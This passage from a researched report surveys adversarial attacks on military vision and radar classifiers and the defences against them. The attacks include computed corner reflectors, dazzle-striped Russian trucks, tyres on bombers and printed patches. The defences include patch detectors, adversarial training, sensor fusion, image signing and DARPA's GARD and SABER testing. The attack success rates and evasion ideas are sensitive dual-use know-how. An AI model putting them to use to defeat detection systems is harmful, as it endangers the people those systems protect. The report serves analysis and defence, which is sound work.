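The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by less than a percentage point and helps considerably, although three reflectors still fool the retrained network more than half the time. Its main drawback, shown in the last row, is that training against reflectors made the network much more vulnerable to pixel changes. Training against pixel changes also gave almost no protection against reflectors. A defender worried about both a hacked data link and a disguised tank would therefore have to train against both kinds of attack, and Peng and colleagues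 don't report a network trained that way.

### Attacks from an unknown direction

Later studies look for other things that a crew could attach to a vehicle. *SAIPAS* reviews proposals including "SAR stickers" (triangular pieces of reflective material) and metasurfaces, panels that change their reflection electronically in response to the radar's signal. It describes metasurfaces as immature and the physical properties of the stickers as uncertain. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) instead changes how the vehicle itself scatters the radar pulses. The paper tests this method on simulated images, which its classifier recognised with 100 per cent accuracy before the attack.

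*SAIPAS* computes one arrangement of three-sided reflectors per vehicle, intended to work from every direction, instead of a new arrangement for each picture. The software simulates each reflector's echo from many directions and averages the classifier's loss over them, much as the designers of printed patches average over angles and lighting. With four reflectors, the attack fooled AConvNet in 69.1 per cent of cases. Four reflectors in random positions, which also covered all directions, fooled it in only 7.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the computed arrangement matters and that the errors aren't merely due to added bright spots.

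The success rate depended heavily on the number of reflectors and on how precisely the attacker knew the radar's direction. Three reflectors succeeded in 40.7 per cent of cases and eight in 82.2 per cent. A single reflector succeeded in 99.2 per cent of cases if the attacker knew the direction exactly, but the rate fell to 47.3 per cent if the estimate could be wrong by up to 45 degrees. These figures suggest that assuming a known direction considerably raised the success rates in earlier studies, though the simulations differ too much for a direct comparison.

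However, "every side" means every compass direction. In the version of MSTAR that the researchers used, seven of the ten classes, including both tanks, have images from only two downward angles, 15 and 17 degrees, so the test doesn't show whether one arrangement would protect a tank from both a low-flying aircraft and a satellite high overhead. The vehicle and the patch of grass under it also stayed the same throughout.

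Arrangements computed on one network were usually less effective against another, but those computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9 per cent of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. All five networks in the study date from 2012 to 2018. Neither this study nor the 2022 one tested a recent model such as SARATR-X, which relies more on the background and so could be either easier or harder to fool with something attached to the vehicle.

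### No measurement on a real vehicle

Nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack with real reflectors on a real vehicle. In 2022, Peng and colleagues left such a test for future work. *SAIPAS*, which the US Air Force's research office supported, states that no attack of this kind on a SAR system has been physically demonstrated, although the literature routinely calls these attacks "physical". Armed forces could have run such tests in secret, since they own both the radars and the tanks.

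The formulas in *SAIPAS* for the echo of a single corner reflector build on a 1995 method whose predictions closely matched measured echoes. But the simulation leaves out how a tank changes the echoes of reflectors mounted on it. Pulses can bounce between the hull and a reflector and create echoes that neither would produce alone, and the turret can block the radar's view of a reflector on the far side. The software also ignores the vehicle's shape when it chooses positions, so it could place a reflector in front of a sight or in the way of the turret. If the tank moves to different ground, the arrangement is no longer the best one, and the crew may have to adjust it.

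A field test would need three sets of radar images of the same vehicle: one without reflectors, one with reflectors in the computed positions, and one with the same reflectors in random positions. Repeating the flights with the vehicle in another field would show how much the classifier had depended on the grass.

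## Hand-made disguises on trucks, aircraft and scale models

Soldiers in Ukraine have put disguises on real vehicles that are much cruder than computed reflectors, which no army has reported mounting on a real tank. Pictures of Russian military trucks covered in bold black and white stripes began to circulate in late May 2026. According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported one of them, a KamAZ, on 30 May. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes KamAZ and Ural trucks with two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover nearly the whole truck, including the wheels.

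### The drones that the stripes are meant to mislead

The stripes appeared while Ukraine was stepping up its attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. Tochnyi, an open-source research group, located 130 such strikes in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. One of the drones used is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene attack drone with a reported price of 4,600 to 6,000 dollars. Its recognition software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), on the Russian site www1.ru, says the stripes are meant to counter the Hornet's optical systems, but cites only "available information". The timing makes this plausible, but it is not an official explanation.

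The stripes' potential effect depends on how much the Hornet decides by itself. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence in which the software may flag an object, a human operator selects it, and the drone then dives on it without further help. Some experts believe that the Hornet can also find and strike targets on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence initiative, said that a human authorises every strike, though AI may help with parts of the process. His statement describes how Ukraine uses its drones and leaves open whether the Hornet could operate without a human.

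### What De Cubber and Humphreys expect

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles these would probably include dark green paint and the "Z" symbol. If the training images contain no striped trucks, he expects the stripes to have a definite effect on the detector's performance.

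He adds that a military detector must not generalise too freely. One trained on army buses, for example, should not report school buses. Ukrainian drones search for targets on roads that soldiers share with civilians, so their software needs to be strict about what counts as a military truck. The stripes may exploit this strictness, which Ukraine can't easily relax.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise, because it makes the trucks look unlike the images the recognition software was trained on. But he expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start again. The swirling design may be an early sign of such changes.

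Both men based their opinions on how such networks learn, and neither reports testing striped trucks. Yet *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab, says that experts "confirm" the effect. Much of the later coverage repeats these two opinions. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* quotes both men from RFE/RL, so it adds no independent support.

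Defense Express is more sceptical. According to UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*, the outlet argues that the British navy's "dazzle" paint of the First World War served to mislead naval rangefinders, made sense only for large ships at long range, and had no noticeable effect on aircraft. This history has little bearing on the trucks, because dazzle paint was supposed to make a submarine crew misjudge a ship's course and speed, not to hide the ship or make it look like something else. Recognising a truck is a different task, and a network could fail where a person at a periscope would not, or the reverse.

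Brave1's spokesman did not say whether the stripes work. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine was also continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. The following month he said that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, according to an Economist article republished in Spanish by Infobae. Brave1 supports the makers of these drones, so it has good reason to say this whether or not it is true.

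### Stripes and the human operator

People can see a striped truck more easily than a green one, so Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to look at the truck, even through a camera. The paint also makes it clear whose truck it is, since nothing else on the road looks like it.

How much this matters depends on how closely the operator watches the video. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software flags 90 per cent of plain trucks but only 50 per cent of striped ones. An operator who oversees several drones might spot 10 per cent of the plain trucks the software misses and, because stripes stand out, 40 per cent of the striped ones. Together, the software and the operator would find 91 per cent of the plain trucks and 70 per cent of the striped ones. An operator who watches a single feed might spot 80 per cent of the plain trucks the software misses and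 95 per cent of the striped ones. The totals would then be 98 and 97.5 per cent, so the paint would make almost no difference.

According to the Economist article, most combat drones still have a human pilot, but AI is likely to take over more of the work as the number of drones grows. Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones in 2026. If each operator has to supervise more drones, the stripes should become more useful.

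Once the operator has selected a truck, the paint probably helps much less. Newdick presumes it is meant to work during the search, not the final dive. In the dive, the software may only have to track a chosen patch of the image from frame to frame, without recognising what it shows. High contrast could even make tracking easier.

Thermal cameras are another problem for the disguise. Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, writes that an operator using one might not even notice the stripes. Newdick likewise expects infrared sensors to be less affected, especially at longer wavelengths. In sunshine, dark paint gets warmer than white paint, so a weak version of the pattern may appear in a thermal image, but at night the engine and exhaust would matter far more. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the outcome depends on the quality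 of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint itself lowers the truck's heat signature, but none of these details is public.

### Why a few photographs can't settle it

None of the reports, the latest from November 2026, gives a measured effect for the disguises. A video of a burning striped truck would show that a drone found it, but not whether the software or a person spotted it, and a picture of an intact striped truck doesn't show that any drone passed over it.

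Comparing the strike rates of striped and plain trucks would be more informative, but it would take many strikes. If 5 per cent of the trucks on a road have stripes and the paint has no effect, about 6.5 of 130 strikes should hit striped trucks. If the paint halves their risk, about 3 should. But even if the paint were useless, 3 or fewer would be hit by chance about one time in ten. The researchers would also have to know how many striped trucks were on the road and whether the army was sending them on safer routes.

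A more direct test would be to run a detector on drone footage of the same truck before and after painting. Ukraine could run a similar test with its own software and recorded video, and may well have done so, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia's best-known earlier disguise uses old tyres. From about August 2023, satellite images showed them on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. Later images showed them on other aircraft, including the Su-34.

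Some observers thought that the tyres on Russian aircraft gave physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours deception as the explanation. An image-matching seeker compares its camera image with a stored library of targets, and rows of tyres make the aircraft match its entry less well. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which find their targets with infrared cameras, and had begun using a version of its own Neptune missile said to do the same.

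Russia also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2. The outlines offer no physical protection, which suggests that somebody at the base was thinking about deceiving cameras. The tyres could still be meant both to protect the aircraft and to deceive cameras. They may also alter an infrared image more than paint does, because rubber covers the metal and warms and cools at a different rate.

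The War Zone says Schuyler Moore confirmed the deception theory when she was chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. At a public discussion in September 2024, Moore called tyres a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She said many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above if somebody puts tyres on its wings.

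In that passage, Moore did not name Russia or any missile, and she gave no figures. Her command was testing recognition software and using AI tools in its targeting, so her remark is good evidence that tyres can interfere with such software, but weaker evidence of what the Russians intended. A missile seeker that compares pictures with a library may also work quite differently from the neural networks Moore had in mind.

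Moore's main concern was how slowly armies update their models. If it takes six months to train a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day, and the model fails again. She wanted the people who use the software to be able to label new images and retrain the model themselves. At the same event, the moderator Gregory Allen cited a colleague's view that models in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

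### Mirrors, mannequins and painted ships

Other improvised disguises followed the stripes in 2026. In August, a video showed a Russian UAZ-452 van covered in mirrors or other reflective panels, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *כדור דיסקו נייד*. In theory, the van has no fixed colour for software to learn because the panels reflect its surroundings. Observers doubted that the disguise would work and said the reflections make the van very conspicuous to people in daylight.

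A warship in the Baltic Fleet was painted to look like houses on the shore. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton had already noticed dark bows and sterns, stripes and chequered patterns on ships at Kronstadt. According to Kiến Thức's *Tàu chiến Nga sơn ngụy trang thành tòa nhà*, Sutton thinks these patterns are meant to confuse recognition software as well as drone operators with low-resolution video. The ships' positions were well known, so the paint can't have been meant to hide where they were. The trucks are a different case, because their stripes make them easier for a person to notice.

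By November, Russian troops were setting up mannequins in uniform beside roads in occupied territory, some on pickup trucks with dummy machine guns. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that they are probably meant to distract drones with machine vision, and that there are no reliable data on whether they do. Because a mannequin is meant to be mistaken for a real target, it should resemble the training images as closely as possible, unlike a striped truck, which is meant to look different from them. The mannequin also has to fool the drone's operator, if there is one.

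### Computed and improvised patterns

The stripes count as adversarial examples if they are meant to make a model err. But nobody has reported that the Russians searched for a pattern that a particular model gets wrong, as the designers of computed patches do. The Russians may simply have made the trucks look unusual. The toy classifier from the first section shows how much difference the search makes.

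Suppose the vehicle fills 2,500 of the picture's 10,000 pixels, and new paint changes each of them by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker knows the weights and can choose the direction of every change, the score falls by

$$2500 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 125,$$

far more than the 6 points needed to change the answer. If the directions have nothing to do with the weights, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only

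$$\sqrt{2500} \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 2.5 .$$

Fewer than one such pattern in a hundred would lower the score by 6.

Broad stripes do better than this because they change neighbouring pixels together. If the weights also have the same sign within blocks of 25 pixels, each of the 100 blocks moves the score by 1.25, and the typical shift rises to 12.5. About a third of all patterns would then change the answer. But shifts in either direction are equally likely, so half of all patterns would make the vehicle easier to recognise, and the painter can't tell which ones without access to the model.

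A deep network may be affected more strongly than this sum suggests, since training does not ensure correct results on pictures unlike any it has seen. The closest available evidence comes from experiments with random patterns, described earlier as controls. Adhikari and colleagues, working with aircraft, and Woo and Lee, working with cars, found that a random pattern can reduce a detector's accuracy by nearly half or more. However, the small detector that Shrestha and colleagues tested missed few vehicles that carried an ordinary printed design. The effect of an arbitrary pattern can therefore range from almost none to very large, depending on the detector. None of these experiments covered a whole vehicle in paint or used a military truck.

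The Economist article compares the stripes to a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 2017, whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle. According to Humphreys, both hide an object's expected features under unexpected ones. The comparison is only partly right, because the turtle's makers designed its pattern to exploit the quirks of machine vision, whereas someone painting a truck, as far as anyone has reported, can only hope that the stripes cause some error.

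But the painter doesn't need a copy of the enemy's model, a substitute for it or a graphics card. Zhang and colleagues at RAND stressed how much an attacker has to know, and painting by hand avoids that obstacle. The stripes' effect may also depend less on which model the enemy uses, since a striped truck differs from the training images of any detector trained only on green trucks, though not every such detector will necessarily fail on it.

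Retraining can undo either kind of disguise. Once the Ukrainians have enough pictures of striped trucks, the stripes may become a liability because, as Newdick notes, a drone could be trained to look for them. Such training works only while the pattern stays the same. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) offers some evidence from computed patches. It describes 24 patches meant to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses, and a second model trained to find the patches themselves. Most of the patches were easier to detect than the vehicles, but the two black and white ones mostly escaped detection because they differed too much from the patches on which the model had trained.

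A computed pattern printed in ordinary ink has the same problem with thermal cameras as a hand-made one, unless its designer has also chosen materials for their appearance in infrared. The two differ more clearly in how visible they are to people. A computed pattern can sometimes look ordinary, because its effect comes from details that influence the model. Yang and Oh (2023), of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, computed patches for pictures of tanks while also optimising them on measures that armies use to assess camouflage. Stripes are harder to make inconspicuous, since they are supposed to work by making the truck look unlike a normal one.

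### Plastic models of a Bradley and a mortar carrier

The US Army has examined hand-made changes under more controlled conditions. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, Yu and Chopra describe a first attempt to learn how changes to a vehicle's appearance affect a convolutional neural network. They made the changes by hand to 1/35 scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, and photographed the models with a smartphone.

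The network combined two standard designs for classifying images, ResNet and Inception, from the Keras software library. Yu and Chopra put together their own set of images of the two vehicles to train it. In their abstract, they report that the physical changes degraded the network's performance, but don't say what the changes were or how far accuracy fell. The result therefore can't be compared with the success rates of computed patches.

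The missing figure would need careful interpretation even if it were available. If the network only had to choose between these two vehicles, guessing would be right half the time, as with the two helicopter classes. The vehicles are also easy to tell apart by the turret, which the Bradley has and the M1064 lacks, so hiding it might cause a large drop in accuracy that would not occur with two similar tanks.

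It is unclear from the abstract whether the training images showed real vehicles or plastic ones. A network trained on real vehicles might do badly even on an unaltered scale model, because plastic, hobby paint and a tabletop are out of distribution. In that case, the altered model should be compared with the same model without alterations rather than with a photograph of a real Bradley.

With that control, scale models have advantages. A researcher can keep the angle, lighting and background the same and change one thing at a time, which is very hard with a moving truck under a drone. If covering one part of the model lowers the score much more than covering another part of equal size, that is good evidence that the network relies on the first part. The finding may well carry over to the real vehicle, since its shape and proportions are close to the model's.

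The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A Bradley is about 6.5 metres long, so the model measures about 19 centimetres, and a phone held one metre away has the same view as a camera 35 metres from the real vehicle. If the phone's focal length is 3,000 pixels, the model is about 560 pixels long in the picture. To imitate a range of one kilometre, the phone would have to be almost 29 metres away. The model would then be about 20 pixels long, and most details of the disguise would disappear. The picture would still lack the haze, dust and vibration of a real flight. The plastic hull also has no engine to heat it, so the test can't show whether the disguise would work against a thermal camera.

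## How the defender can respond

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one detector can expose it to another, because a defender can train software to look for the pattern. Adam Van Etten of IQT Labs, an American research group, tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. He pasted ten published patches, including some of the Dutch ones for aircraft, onto 1,667 satellite image tiles. The patches varied randomly in size and position, according to Van Etten's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. He then trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 other images, it reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, so the detector found almost every patch and drew almost no false boxes.

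But it had trained on the same ten patches that it had to find, and an enemy is unlikely to publish a pattern before using it. Van Etten's second test, with the 24 vehicle patches mentioned earlier, is more realistic. He pasted them into drone images and trained the patch detector on only ten of them. Without patches, the vehicle detector had an F1 of 0.55. These are the averages with patches:

| Patches | F1 for finding the vehicles | F1 for finding the patches |
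|---|---|---|
| Ten used to train the patch detector | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Twelve new ones | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Two new ones in black and white | 0.25 and 0.38 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

Across all 24 patches, the F1 score for finding them was 0.68, 24 per cent higher than the 0.55 for finding vehicles without patches. A score of 0.68 could still mean that the software misses 32 of 100 patches and also draws 32 false boxes.

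The patch detector found the twelve new patches almost as easily as the familiar ones, which is good evidence that such a detector can learn what these patterns have in common. The two black and white patches show how an attacker could respond. One of them hid vehicles better than any other patch in the set, and the patch detector mostly missed it. Its difference from the training patches may not fully explain the miss, because the detector found six other patches with "gray" in their names, with scores of 0.61 to 0.89.

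False alarms could be a bigger problem in service than in these tests. Suppose a patch detector examines 100,000 ordinary vehicles and 100 patched ones. If it catches 99 per cent of the patched vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, it raises 99 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

### Removing the patch from the picture

Other defences don't need prior examples of similar patches. Entropy-based methods, which *AutoDetect* describes, look for areas with an unusually dense and irregular mixture of pixel values. Many then black out the suspicious area and run the ordinary detector on the rest of the image. *DisPatch* (2025) instead uses an image generator to replace the area with harmless content.

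*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists best results of 88 to 94 per cent for several patch defences, all on public image sets such as INRIA and CASIA. One of them, Jedi, did much worse in an aerial test. *ARMOR*, the 2026 study of car detectors, found that Jedi performed about as poorly as PAD, a newer method that looks for areas that differ from their surroundings and compress differently. On images of the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed, a roof patch lowered the average confidence for cars from 0.96 to 0.36. PAD raised it to 0.48, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

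The *ARMOR* researchers suspect that PAD missed patches because the patches were smooth and the street also contained odd-looking areas such as construction sites. In one example, PAD found and masked one of two patches, but the detector still missed the car underneath. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues that also indicates that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well it restores detection.

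Detecting an adversarial patch may be enough for an army, even if the software can't tell what is under it. Few people would put such a patch on a vehicle they didn't mind the enemy finding, so an analyst has reason to look at the spot.

An attacker who knows about the patch detector can compute a pattern that lowers both its score and the vehicle detector's. *ARMOR* cites work by Carlini and Wagner (2017) that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. But the attacker needs copies of both models, or substitutes similar enough for the attack to transfer, so keeping the patch detector secret gives the attacker a second unknown model. The defender can also replace the patch detector without changing the main system. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), researchers lack collections of patches for testing such software, which slows progress.

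### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. In each round, the software computes the most damaging change to the training images, then adjusts the network to give the right answers anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make, and the other symbols are as before. The inner part is an attack and the outer part is ordinary training. If the attack takes 20 steps, each update of the network needs about 21 gradient calculations instead of one. For patches, *IPG* (2025) explains that computing a new one for every training step is impractical because a patch can appear in so many positions.

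Adversarial training may also make the network less accurate on unaltered images. *ARMOR* cites one adversarially trained detector whose mAP on such images fell by 36 per cent. When the *ARMOR* researchers tried adversarial training with their few hundred aerial images, it was unstable and gave bad results even without an attack.

Their own method uses random patches instead of computed ones, and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes during part of the training. The random patches teach the network that a car with a pattern on its roof is still a car. The blackening forces it to rely on the car and not on the street. The researchers trained YOLOv3 on 780 images and tested it on 63 others from the same street. These are the average confidences for cars as they added each step:

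| Training | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed on the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With a phase of blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| With a last phase that mixes both kinds of image | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Blacking out the background provided most of the protection against an attacker who has the trained detector. This step also taught the network that anything not black was a car, so it drew many false boxes until the last phase corrected the problem.

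The method doesn't need extra labels or a picture of the enemy's pattern. This is an advantage over retraining on photographs of newly painted vehicles, such as Russia's striped trucks, which can begin only after the vehicles have appeared. On the street, the method lowered the detector's confidence slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92. The drop was much larger in a test with motion blur, in which the researchers filmed palm-sized model cars driven by pull-back motors. Without a patch, the ordinary detector's confidence was 0.95, while the protected one's was 0.65.

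The protection also held against a printed patch on a car's roof, with an average confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary training. The researchers give the same figures for cars without a patch as in the digital test, so they apparently did not film the same cars without the patch as a control. They also report no test of a printed random pattern.

An attacker who knows the method can still lower the detector's scores considerably. The average of 0.62 in the table has a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars fall below 0.5. When the researchers varied the attack, the best version lowered the average to 0.48. They did not compute a patch on the ground around the car against the trained detector, because it would have taken over 600 times as much computation. An older ground patch, computed without knowledge of the defence,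 had little effect. Robustness to one kind of attack may not extend to another, as with the radar network that became more vulnerable to pixel changes after training against reflectors.

The *ARMOR* results also suggest a simpler defence that the researchers do not discuss, which is to lower the detector's confidence threshold. With ordinary training, the strongest patch lowered confidence to 0.14 but average precision only to 0.95. Nearly all the cars still scored higher than nearly all the false boxes, so a much lower threshold might have recovered most of the cars. This probably works best with a fixed camera over a familiar street. In unfamiliar terrain, a low threshold would let through many more false boxes, and an attacker could deliberately add to them.

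### A second sensor or a second model

A pattern that misleads one camera may have little effect on another, as TNO found when it moved its patterns between visible and infrared video. How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a visible-light detector finds a patched tank 20 per cent of the time and an infrared one finds it 80 per cent of the time, independently. If one detection is enough for an alarm, the system finds the tank in

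$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 84\%$$

of cases. If both have to agree, it finds the tank in only 16 per cent, which is worse than the infrared detector alone. Accepting either detection also means accepting both detectors' false alarms.

In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kalin, Noever and colleagues proposed using imagery from several sources in this way. They trained six copies of MobileNetV2, a small classifier, on VEDAI, a public set of aerial pictures of vehicles with matching colour and infrared images. Each copy learned from one version of the pictures: full colour, red, green, blue, grey or infrared. The copies classified between 74 and 80 per cent of test images correctly, with the infrared copy the least accurate. They then computed six kinds of digital attack on one version and applied them to the others.

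The infrared model resisted two of the six attacks, the fast gradient sign method and a close relative, when they came from another version of the pictures. These two were also the least successful overall. The other four defeated the classifiers for most versions. The researchers left countermeasures to future work.

This is weak evidence for combining sensors. Kalin and colleagues write that a classifier using both kinds of image can recognise a vehicle draped in an adversarial patch, but they report no results for such a classifier or for a patch. They tested separate models and recommended choosing the infrared one against the two weak attacks. VEDAI's infrared images are also near infrared, which is mostly reflected sunlight, so they don't show whether a vehicle's heat would reveal it.

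An attacker can target the infrared camera too. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) describes aluminium stickers on two real Mercedes cars that hid them from an infrared detector in 91.5 per cent of cases. Randomly shaped stickers succeeded in only 6.2 per cent, so most of the effect came from the computed shapes. Against six detectors that the researchers had not used to compute the shapes, the success rate was 73 to 96 per cent, which is unusually good transfer for a physical attack. The cars were civilian, and the reported rates are for infrared detectors only, so an attacker would still have to deceive the ordinary camera at the same time. In the example above, if the infrared detector's success also fell to 20 per cent, the combined rate would fall from 84 to 36 per cent.

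Running a second model on the same images is cheaper than adding a second camera. *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, a review by Chen and Chu (2024), describes work by Lu and colleagues that averages the outputs of several detectors without retraining them. Averaging helps only if the models fail on different images, which is less likely if they started from the same public network or were trained on the same photographs. Chen and Chu also cite a 2017 study in which He and colleagues questioned whether combined defences are much stronger than their parts. Weight and power limit how many models a small drone can run, but a ground station can run more.

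*Digital-to-Physical Transfer* also suggests checking for consistency over time. If a detector follows a truck along a road and then loses it in an open field, software can flag the place where it was last seen. This catches a pattern that works only from some angles, but not one that hides the truck in every frame.

### What human reviewers can catch

People can easily spot a striped truck or a bright square on a wing. A faint perturbation leaves what looks like an ordinary picture of a tank, so the analyst may notice that something is wrong only because the detector has drawn no box around the tank.

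The analyst has to look at the picture to notice that. Van Lier and colleagues describe searching camera streams for targets as tedious and exhausting, and note that a few operators have to interpret several streams while doing other work.

Armies could have people check a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. Suppose analysts can check 2,000 of these images a day, and five of the day's images show a tank the software missed. The chance that an analyst sees at least one of the five is about 67 per cent if there are 10,000 images, but under 10 per cent if there are 100,000. Reviewing images with patch alarms or disagreements between sensors first would use the analysts' time better, but only if those alarms aren't mostly false.

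An attacker who expects human review can make the pattern duller or closer to normal camouflage, though this makes it somewhat less effective against the software. The attacker can also flood the analysts with decoys. Chen and Chu place human review mainly after the mission, when the images reach the ground, which is too late for a drone that selects and strikes its own target.

### Traces of a faint pattern

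A computer may easily detect a perturbation that people can't see. Van Lier and colleagues point out that their pattern adds high frequencies to the image, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Genuine images usually contain little detail that fine, because the lens blurs the scene slightly. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different widths, would show the extra energy in the narrowest waves.

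The pattern can also make compressed files larger. Lossless compression saves space by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and storing only the error. Suppose a normal frame of 640 by 480 pixels compresses to 3 bits per pixel, or 115,200 bytes. If a perturbation raises or lowers every pixel by 8 grey levels in a random-looking order, the file must also record the direction of each change. This adds up to one bit per pixel, so the frame grows by as much as a third, to 153,600 bytes.

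TNO proposed these checks but did not test them. A rainy scene, a forest or a noisy sensor at night would also produce larger files, so the software would have to know what is normal for each camera and setting. The checks also have to examine the images after the attacker has altered them.

A universal perturbation has another weakness, because it is the same in every frame. If a drone is moving, software can average the fine detail of many frames. The scene changes and largely cancels out, while the pattern stays. Suppose the fine detail at a given pixel typically varies by 20 grey levels. Over 900 independent frames, its average shrinks to about

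$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{900}} \approx 0.7$$

grey levels, far less than a perturbation of up to 8. Neighbouring video frames aren't independent, so in practice the software would need more than the 30 seconds of video that 900 frames make up.

An attacker who knows about these checks can make the attack harder to detect by alternating between several patterns or computing a smoother one. However, a smoother pattern has fewer ways to influence the network, so it would probably need a larger epsilon, which people might notice.

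Lossy compression such as JPEG, which discards fine detail, might remove part of a faint pattern. It helps much less against patches that the attacker has made smooth for printing. In the *ARMOR* test, a JPEG-based defence called SHIELD raised the confidence for patched cars only from 0.36 to 0.42.

### Signing images at the camera

A defender can also make it harder to alter images unnoticed. The camera computes a short digest of every frame and signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The receiving computer recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes even one pixel by one grey level in transit, the check fails. The signature should also cover the time and frame number, or an attacker could replay old footage with valid signatures.

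A signature protects the images only between signing and checking. A compromised camera would sign altered frames as genuine. If equipment on the drone compresses the video after signing, the check fails on genuine images too, so the signing has to come after compression. An intruder in the receiving computer can alter the images after the check, and an attacker would have to insert TNO's three-channel pattern in that computer anyway. The computer should therefore check the signature as close to the detector as possible.

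Signing does nothing against a physical attack, because an image of a tank with a patch on its roof is genuine.

### What official programmes test

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) that looked for defences against broad categories of attack, since existing ones tended to stop only particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*. The programme produced public tools, including a test platform called Armory, a software toolbox for attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches.

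GARD has ended. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the resulting defences state of the art, but the article gives no figures for how well they work on military systems.

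SABER, the successor on the testing side, is setting up a team to attack AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the agency wants this because nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

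The planned tests are closer to the real problem than most published experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each event lasts at least seven days, and the attackers have to consider several sensors at once. The organisers vary how noticeable the attacks are and how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. They also measure how the attacks affect the decisions of the human supervising the system, which success rates for a detector alone don't measure.

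SABER is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The whole programme should last about two years, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

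Kitware says it will also develop techniques to protect against attacks, but according to DARPA's answers, SABER assesses vulnerability and does not fund defences. The attackers will, however, share what they learn with the teams whose systems they attack. Anyone who wants to publish results needs DARPA's approval, and much of the work is secret, so the most realistic measurements of these attacks may never become public.

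## Military imagery compared with public benchmark images

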